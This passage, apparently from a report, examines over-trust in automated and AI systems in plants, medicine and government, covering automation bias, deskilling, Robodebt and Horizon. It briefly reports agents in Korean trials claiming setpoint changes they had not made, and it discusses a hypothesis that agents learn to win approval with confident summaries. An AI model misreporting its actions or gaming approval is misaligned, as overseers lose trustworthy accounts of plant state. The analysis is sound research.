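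There is direct evidence for parts of this. NERC documented that data centres with similar dip counters left the grid together, and Waymo documented that requests from one fleet overwhelmed one group of remote workers. Neither case shows identical models making the same error at many industrial sites, and there seems to be no public record of that happening. Even with dip counters, which are fixed rules, NERC found that data centres responded in several ways, depending on their equipment and their owners' settings.

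Extending these cases to language-model agents is an inference that could overstate or understate the risk. Copies of one model at different plants would have different instructions, sensors and documents, and Joo and Kim found in experiments that local text changed what an agent concluded. These differences should spread the mistakes out. But if a model tends to overlook a certain kind of hazard, all its copies may overlook it, and a heatwave can present the same hazard to every plant in a region. Buying agents from several vendors would help less than it appears to if the vendors build on the same underlying model.

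Having the same software everywhere also makes repairs faster. After the power cut, Waymo updated its whole fleet so that the software registers when a car is in a blackout and sends fewer confirmation requests. A mistake in that update would also have reached every car, which is a reason to install such changes at a few sites first.

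## When a person trusts an automated decision too much

Suppose the resin company responds to its lost batch by requiring an operator to approve each of the agent's actions. The operator can then stop a bad setpoint, whether it comes from a missing constraint, a drifting sensor or a second agent that has just slowed the pumps. This protection depends on how carefully the operator checks each proposal, and an operator who has approved 300 good ones in a row has little obvious reason to study the next.

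### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is an action, such as approving a setpoint without looking at the temperature trend. An operator who distrusts the agent may still approve everything because forty alarms are waiting, and one who trusts it may check anyway because the procedure requires it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the other influences on reliance.

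Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. Trust based only on the system's average performance can still be miscalibrated. Suppose the agent's proposals are right 99 per cent of the time in ordinary weather but only 60 per cent of the time on very hot days, which make up a twentieth of the year. Overall it is right about 97 per cent of the time. An operator who always treats it as 97 per cent reliable trusts it slightly too little for most of the year and far too much on very hot days. Over-trust therefore means relying on a system more than its reliability in the current situation warrants, and under-trust means relying on it less than that reliability warrants.

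In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They reserve "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people who have to work with the result.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss a problem it does not flag, even when other available information reveals the error. An operator who approves the agent's 84 °C although a gauge shows that the cooling water is warm makes an error of commission. One who overlooks the warm water because the agent did not mention it makes an error of omission. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. An operator may be complacent for months without consequence, and one who checks the gauge diligently may still follow the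 agent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treat the two as closely related. They argue that in both, the person gives too little attention to the information that would expose the error, sometimes even while looking at it.

### A better agent and a less careful operator

Let p be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, and d the share of those wrong proposals that the operator catches. The share of proposals that are wrong and go through anyway is

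p(1 − d)

Suppose the company replaces its agent with a better one, and the operator comes to check less. All the figures are invented.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Caught by the operator | 40 (80% of the wrong ones) | 3 (30% of the wrong ones) |
| Wrong changes made to the plant | 10 (1%) | 7 (0.7%) |

The newer agent makes 80 per cent fewer mistakes, but the number of wrong changes that go through falls by only 30 per cent. Multiplying the new agent's error rate by the operator's old miss rate gives two wrong changes, but seven occur because the operator no longer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. Like the calculation for the reactor's alarm and trip, this one works only if the two safeguards fail independently, and here the operator's behaviour depends on the agent's.

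The newer agent is still the safer of the two, and would be only as bad as the old one even if the operator caught nothing. But it can easily lose this advantage. If the company uses it for twice as many decisions, the 2,000 proposals lead to 14 wrong changes instead of ten. There are also 14 if the number of decisions stays the same but the newer agent turns out to be wrong 2 per cent of the time and the operator still catches only 30 per cent of the errors.

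Operators will probably check less with the newer agent, because they get less practice at finding errors and less reward for looking. An operator who sees 20 proposals a shift meets a wrong one about once a shift with the older agent and about once every five shifts with the newer one. Experiments are needed to measure how much checking declines.

### Experiments with older automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, had people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine. The routine sometimes missed a fault, which the participants then had to notice themselves. Its reliability stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes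 for others. Participants with the changing routine detected about 82 per cent of its failures, compared with about 33 per cent for those with the constant one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The constant-reliability group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor, so the experiment is better evidence about predictability than about high reliability. It does not directly show that people check a better system less. A second experiment showed how much competing work matters. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

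In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the two errors that make up automation bias. Eighty students completed a simulated flight, half with only gauges and half with gauges and an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students had learned in training that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only gauges responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time. These figures cover only the times when the aid was wrong, so they don't measure any benefit it had when it was right.

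*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment that more closely resembled work in an industrial plant. Its 24 participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system and had to keep the cabin air within limits. An aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers recorded which readings each person consulted before accepting a diagnosis, and compared them with the readings needed to verify it. This measured complacency directly, whereas in the 1993 experiment it was inferred from missed failures. Participants generally checked too little, and those who accepted a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

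Some participants saw the aid give false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked significantly more, though the training did not eliminate the problem. The experiment is too small to show how large the benefit is, but it suggests that reading about the agent's limitations in a manual is much less effective than watching it fail.

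The aids in these three experiments were simple programs, not modern AI, with errors the researchers had planned. None of them could cite a manual or write a plausible justification for a wrong answer.

### Nurses and pathologists with AI advice

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patient cases and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction, AI annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither.

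Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100 per cent. The university's account does not explain how these percentages were calculated, so they are best read as showing only the direction and rough size of the effects. The annotations had very little influence. Participants followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the data beside it did not support it. This suggests that an operator may not catch a bad setpoint even if the agent displays its evidence next to it.

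Most of those participants were still in training. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate shown. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

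Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an estimate fell on the wrong side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for a genetic test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right without the AI followed its advice to the wrong side. In 29, an expert who had been wrong followed correct advice to the right side. The AI improved the estimates on average, but at this threshold it caused slightly more errors than it corrected.

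The denominator of the 7 per cent figure includes all the cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the experts accepted more than 7 per cent of the advice that could have misled them. But some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and there was no second round without AI to check this. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The average error in such cases rose from about 19 to 28 percentage points.

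Averages also hide how much people differ in their tendency to accept wrong suggestions. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts annotated documents using automatic suggestions, some of which were wrong. The median expert accepted 17 per cent of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8 per cent and another 58 per cent. The expert who accepted 58 per cent was more accurate than average when working alone. A company that tests its operators only on how well they run the plant by hand could therefore miss an operator who accepts many wrong suggestions.

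### A trial with 2,784 people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a much larger trial as evidence that people correct an AI system less often when correcting it takes effort. In the trial, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), researchers paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten figures that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand so that they could control the errors.

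Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 for the others. A statistical model that controlled for other factors found no difference in accuracy. The extra effort made people more inclined to accept figures, whether right or wrong. That tendency is worse in a plant, where one wrong setpoint can do far more harm than an unnecessary correction.

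Contrary to common assumptions, workers checked figures no differently whether the first three were correct or wrong, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy. Three examples may be too few to build trust, and the bonus was only 75 pence. People who liked AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, but Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the workers, and attitudes may be correlated with other differences between people.

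The type of error mattered much more than any of these conditions. Workers caught 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31 per cent of the mistakes that required understanding the accounting rules. Similarly, an operator would probably notice if an agent proposed 840 °C, but would have to understand how the feed rate and the cooling water interact to see that 84 °C is dangerous today.

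Four of the seven suggested figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so the trial cannot show how people would respond to very reliable suggestions. It also cannot show whether people would have done better without suggestions, because everybody received them.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to an industrial control room. In Turin, 47 graduate students of chemical engineering dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had on-screen procedures. The other also had an AI system that predicted failures, gave their root cause and suggested exact control values, such as how far to open a nitrogen valve.

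The students with AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the correct procedure more accurately, and found the work less demanding. Eye tracking showed that they concentrated on the AI's suggestions rather than the procedures. They also scored lower on questionnaires about situational awareness, which means understanding what the plant is doing and will do next. The paper's results and discussion do not support the statement in its abstract that the system increased situational awareness.

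Losing awareness does little harm while the advice is good. Abbas and colleagues deliberately treated the AI's advice as optimal, so their experiment could not show whether the students would have noticed a bad suggestion. Even with good advice, the consequences for the plant were about as serious in the group with AI as in the group without it. When alarms came in faster than the students could handle them, those with AI became less accurate and found it harder to follow the suggestions precisely.

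People can report trusting an AI whose advice they did not closely follow, so researchers should not treat a measure of trust as a measure of reliance. In one experiment, a student mostly used the written procedures, departed from the AI's suggestions and failed to control the fault, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than a student who had followed it closely. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the first student believed the AI would have done better. This comparison involves only two people, and the stated group sizes of 23 and 25 do not add up to the total of 47, so the experiment's details deserve some caution.

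### Who decides what the right answer was?

To measure how often people over-trust automated advice, researchers must know when the advice was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Judged by the labels in a public database, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent. But a radiologist and two trainee radiologists considered 23 of the 50 images impossible to classify. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which could be due to chance. Whether the students seemed to over-rely on the AI also depended on how the researchers treated the doubtful images.

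The radiologists disagreed a good deal among themselves, so their verdict is not final either. The same problem arises in industrial plants. Engineers can tell afterwards that a reactor overheated, but two experienced engineers may disagree about whether 81 or 82 °C was the better setpoint on a warm afternoon. A company that measures over-trust by counting disputed setpoints as errors may mostly be measuring differences of opinion.

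### When it is sensible to check less

Relying on a reliable system is often the right thing to do. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argue that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who checks them on the best possible schedule will miss some events. Before calling anybody complacent, researchers should work out how often that person ought to check the instruments and compare this with how often they do.

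The comparison can be done for the resin reactor. Suppose the agent moves to a bad setpoint once every 500 hours on average, and each hour at that setpoint costs the company €4,000. A proper check always finds the mistake and costs €16 of the operator's time. If the operator checks every T hours, a mistake lasts T/2 hours on average, so the expected cost per hour is

16/T + (4,000/500) × T/2 = 16/T + 4T

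This is lowest when T = 2, at €16 an hour. Checking every eight hours would cost €34 an hour, which is complacent. Checking every half-hour would also cost €34, which is excessively sceptical. In general, if a check costs c, mistakes occur at a rate λ and each hour of a mistake costs h, the best interval is

T = √(2c / λh)

Suppose a new agent makes a mistake only once every 2,000 hours, which raises the best interval between checks to four hours. An operator who switches from checking every two hours to every four is behaving sensibly. Each mistake lasts twice as long as before, but mistakes are rare enough that the plant spends half as much time at bad setpoints. Some of the decline in checking that experimenters observe may also be a sensible response to more reliable automation.

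The defence fails when conditions change and the operator keeps checking at the same interval. If the agent goes wrong every five hours during a heatwave, the best interval between checks is 12 minutes, and an operator who still checks every two hours is badly complacent. The operator can avoid this only by recognising that the agent has become less reliable. No such schedule can protect a reactor that passes its alarm limit in 11 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the company pays for all the damage, so it gives the wrong answer if the neighbours pay for some of it.

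Moray and Inagaki's objection applies most directly to the 1993 flight experiment, which measured complacency by missed failures. Bahner and colleagues did compare people's checking with a standard, but that standard required people to check every relevant reading before every diagnosis, which may be more than an ideal operator would need to do. The objection matters least when contrary evidence is already on the screen and takes almost no effort to read, as it was for the nursing students.

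### People who trust too little

Trusting an automated system too little also causes harm. *Humans and Automation* attributes this disuse largely to false alarms, and points out that designers often ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm sounds for 99 per cent of dangerous states in the reactor and 1 per cent of safe ones. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 readings will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only 9 per cent of the alarms are real, so an operator can learn from experience to ignore them.

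People can also abandon a system that is better than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion and found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it outperformed human forecasters. Rosbach and colleagues noticed a similar reluctance among the pathologists, who seldom accepted advice that contradicted their first judgement, whether the advice was right or wrong. Plant workers have done the same, such as the operators who turned off advanced control and the mill staff who went back to running processes by hand.

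Simply encouraging operators to be suspicious is therefore a poor remedy. The sceptics in the emissions trial were more accurate because most of the figures that counted were wrong. If an agent is right 99 per cent of the time, an operator who rejects one good proposal in ten will turn down 99 good proposals per 1,000 to catch at most ten bad ones. That may be worthwhile if a bad setpoint can burst the tank and rejecting a good one causes a five-minute delay, but not for a small change to the lighting in a warehouse.

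### What probably holds for plant operators

Few of the participants in these experiments were doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task or special knowledge of it. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did a realistic version of their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly.

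In the older literature, however, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and they concluded that simple practice and instructions did not prevent either. The two conclusions are compatible if expertise reduces the problem without removing it. The pathologist study is consistent with this, since the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI but some still followed its wrong advice. Trained operators probably over-trust less than students do, and the percentages from student experiments should not be used in a plant's safety calculations.

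The effect of competing work seems likely to carry over to control rooms. An operator there may supervise dozens of loops, answer the telephone and deal with alarms, which is much more like the flight simulator than the condition where people only had to monitor. Errors that take understanding to catch should still be harder to spot, because the difficulty depends on the error as much as on the person. False reports that look normal should also be hard to catch, like the setpoint changes that Joo and Kim's agents reported but had not made.

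Other differences make predictions harder. Operators know their plant, are responsible for what happens to it, and may be standing near it. A reactor also gives feedback, since its temperature rises after a bad decision, while a wrongly labelled image looks the same. On the other hand, experimenters have to fit several failures into a short session, while an operator may go months without one, and people are probably less alert to errors that rare.

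Language-model agents may make the problem worse. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such models often state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, and that users can mistake fluency for reliability. None of these experiments tested trained operators running a process with a language-model agent that occasionally proposed a bad setpoint, so the size of the effect in a plant is unknown. The experiments were also too short to measure what happens when an operator works with the same agent for years and gradually loses the skill needed to judge its proposals.

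## How organisations come to rely on a system they no longer check

Over-trust can spread from one operator to a whole company through decisions that each look sensible. Suppose the resin company's agent has run the reactor well for two years. The manager cuts the night shift from three operators to one, because three had too little to do. The operators no longer run batches by hand, so they get out of practice. The laboratory, which used to test a sample from the reactor every two hours, now tests only the finished resin. One night the remaining operator thinks the mixture looks too thick. The agent reports a normal batch, and the operator has no sample or colleague to back up the suspicion, so the batch continues.

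The agent's good record encouraged each of these cuts, but that record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that ruins one batch in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 batches without ruining any (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Cutting the checks also makes the agent's record look better. If the agent chooses a bad setpoint 20 times a year and the company reviews half of its decisions, the company finds about ten of the mistakes. If it reviews only a tenth, it finds about two. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but the company counts 80 per cent fewer, and the manager can use that figure to justify cutting the reviews again.

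### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, so her argument applies almost directly to the resin reactor. She observes that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet leave operators whatever tasks the designers could not automate. Usually those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that automation takes away what people need to do either task well.

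Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Because such skills fade without practice, an operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice. The task is also harder because something has usually gone wrong by then and the plant needs unusual actions.

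Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge. People easily remember only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom lessons cannot replace. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The reactor with two competing agents would take about that long to reach its safety trip.

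Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

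Her deepest objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person can, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

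These problems may stay hidden for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant have often run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. A company that automates today therefore saves money at once and may notice the lost skills only when its older operators retire. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

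The argument has limits. Bainbridge drew on experiments about manual control and attention, but she did not measure how quickly a plant's staff lose their skills or how many accidents result. She also cites research in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, although people did better by hand when they controlled only one loop. She accepts that a process should shut down automatically if it can do so simply and cheaply, in which case nobody has to take over. The resin reactor probably qualifies, but an aircraft in flight does not. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to look for ironies that persisted.

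### Measuring skill loss in doctors

Some of the first measurements of skill loss with modern AI come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting these growths. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived.

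Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about a fifth of the original rate. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

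Budzyń and colleagues do not claim that the AI caused the whole fall. They compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The rate also fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway.

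Two other results are also reasons for caution. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination hardly changed. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still lower than their unaided rate before the AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but something else about the second period may have lowered both the aided and unaided rates.

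*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

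| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before, after adjustment for differences between patients where necessary. But the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations once they no longer had the AI.

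The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it may be less a loss of skill than a habit of relaxing that doctors carry over from days with AI to days without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites as reassuring a third study, in which unaided detection held up over about three years of AI use. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with ordinary practice over that time, which could hide a loss.

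A plant operator's manual skills seem likely to fade more than these doctors' skills did. The doctors handled the instrument themselves in every examination, and the AI only marked suspicious spots on the screen, whereas an operator whose agent acts alone may go for months without controlling the reactor. Nobody appears to have measured this with industrial agents, so it is hard to be sure.

### Does oversight wear people down?

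Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that nobody can test an agent on every sequence of actions it might take, so people have to supervise it while it works. But an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. People tire and start to approve by habit. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose track of what is happening and get less practice in the skills they need to spot mistakes.

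Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could affect the agent too. Developers often train their systems on people's reactions. Suppose the resin agent's vendor treats each approval as a sign of a good proposal. Tired operators approve short, confident summaries most readily, so the next version of the agent writes more of them, which makes careful checking even less likely. Approval would then be a proxy objective, and the agent would get better at winning it without necessarily getting better at running the reactor.

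The paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for different parts of its argument varies a good deal.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People often accept wrong automated advice | Measured in many experiments |
| Doctors find fewer adenomas without AI after they start using it | Measured in one observational study, and not confirmed by the Norwegian trial |
| Heavy users of AI tools think less critically | A correlation among 666 people who rated their own behaviour |
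| People who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions | Early measurements, taken during writing and not during oversight |
| Supervising agents for months makes people worse at it | Inferred from the findings above, from older automation and from workers' own accounts |
| Careless approvals train agents to invite more of them | A hypothesis, with no documented case in the paper |

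The slogan also groups together effects that last for very different lengths of time. An operator who is tired at the end of a shift recovers with sleep. One who has lost track of the reactor's state may need half an hour to catch up. One who has forgotten how to run a batch by hand needs weeks of practice, and one who never learned has no skill to recover. More breaks will therefore reduce operators' fatigue but won't restore lost skills.

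Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while a person overseeing an agent has to authorise steps in a plan already under way. That makes the task harder, but people may still be able to learn it. In the life-support experiment, people who had seen the diagnostic aid fail checked it more carefully afterwards. The claim that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it is best read as a warning about what happens when a company makes no effort to prevent this.

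### Australia's Robodebt

Organisations can stop checking even a simple system, as the Australian government did with its welfare programme Robodebt. The government used the programme in its main form from 2016 to 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Robodebt used arithmetic, not AI, so its lessons are more about the organisation than the technology. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in 2023.

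Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for the year or for a period of employment. The programme compared this total with the earnings the person had declared. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the programme recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the total in equal amounts each fortnight.

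A simplified example with invented rates shows what could go wrong. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. For earnings of y dollars a fortnight, the benefit is

B(y) = max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, y − 100))

A woman has no work for the first half of the year and correctly claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

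| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit according to the average | A$50 | Not relevant, as she made no claim |

She earned A$26,000 in the year, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. On that basis she should have received only A$50 in each of the first 13 fortnights, and the system claims back 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the calculation would have been right. The method therefore worked worst for people with irregular earnings, such as students and casual workers, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year.

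Robodebt caused harm while its software worked as specified. The software divided income totals into averages and used them as a proxy for what people had earned in each fortnight. Officials had used averaging before, but staff had normally examined each case and could ask employers for pay records. The new system removed most of that work. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and people who received letters had to find payslips that were often several years old.

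When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have owed something, but averaging their income could not prove it. The Royal Commission called the programme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from people who had suffered anxiety and gone into debt, and from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for money.

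The government was warned from the start. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year omitted this. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, told the head of her department in 2017 that the system was treating people wrongly. That year, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that an average could not establish a debt. The department continued to use the method in other cases and did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a published ruling with wider effect. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had confirmed that the method had no legal basis and while a court challenge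 was under way.

These warnings failed partly because officials trusted the computer too much, but also because the government had counted on the savings. The Royal Commission also found dishonesty and collusion among those who kept the legal problem hidden. Some officials relied on the system because they did not know it was wrong, while others had good reason to suspect it but found it easier to continue. Those who objected could correct single cases or report their concerns to someone senior, but none of them had the power to stop the calculation.

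### The Post Office's Horizon system

In Britain, the Post Office trusted an accounting system that really was faulty. The system, Horizon, was supplied by Fujitsu and went into post offices from 1999. Its errors sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as real and demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Some of the accused went to prison, and others lost their homes or businesses.

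Horizon was supposed to keep correct accounts and sometimes failed to, so its errors were malfunctions that a better programmer could have fixed. Better programming would not have fixed Robodebt's errors, because they were in the system's design. Careful testing would only have confirmed that it divided annual earnings correctly.

But both organisations expected the person accused to disprove the computer's figure, and that person often lacked the records to do so. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Post Office helpline staff told sub-postmasters who called that nobody else was having trouble, which kept them from comparing their cases. The Post Office also denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, though they could.

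Led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the early versions of Horizon were not reliable, and compared the Post Office's position to insisting that the earth is flat. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

A similar injustice could arise in a plant if a company treated its agent's reports as the authoritative account of events. Suppose an agent reported a setpoint change that it had not made, as happened in the Korean trials, and the batch then overheated. A manager might blame the operator. The plant's command log would clear the operator if the company had kept it and somebody was willing to compare it with the agent's account.

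### Passive loss of control

Passive loss of control occurs when people stop exercising control over AI even though nothing prevents them from exercising it. In discussions of AI, loss of control often means instead that a system resists people's attempts to stop it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in a footnote to the *International AI Safety Report*. They describe the passive kind as widespread adoption of AI undermining human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society.

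The chapter on loss of control then concentrates on AI systems that evade oversight rather than on passive loss of control. The report returns to some of the same problems under risks to human autonomy, where it covers automation bias and declining skills. It mentions the argument that people with weaker decision-making skills could become less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, which might make institutions less accountable. Bengio and colleagues call such wider effects "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them.

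That caution is reasonable for a whole society, where nobody can say when reliance becomes a loss of control. There is better evidence from single organisations. At any time, the Australian government could have switched off Robodebt and the Post Office could have stopped prosecuting people using Horizon data. Neither system was AI or did anything to protect itself, which shows that passive loss of control does not depend on how capable the technology is.

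Passive loss of control can also become hard to reverse. At first, the resin company's operators can take over at any time but seldom do. Later, the last person who has run a batch by hand retires, and switching off the agent means stopping production. The company can survive that, since a stopped reactor is safe and the loss is only money. The operators of a power grid could not stop while they trained new staff, so they would face strong pressure to keep running a system they had doubts about.

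### Companies that change course

A more optimistic view is that organisations notice when a tool fails and get rid of it. Starbucks's system for counting stock illustrates this, but also shows how a manual check can disappear. The Next Web's *Starbucks’ AI tool didn’t die in a pilot* summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, which drew on dozens of employees and on NomadGo, the startup that built the tool. By the end of September 2025, Starbucks had put the tool into all 11,300 cafés it runs in North America. Staff pointed an iPad at the shelves and the software counted the stock in view.

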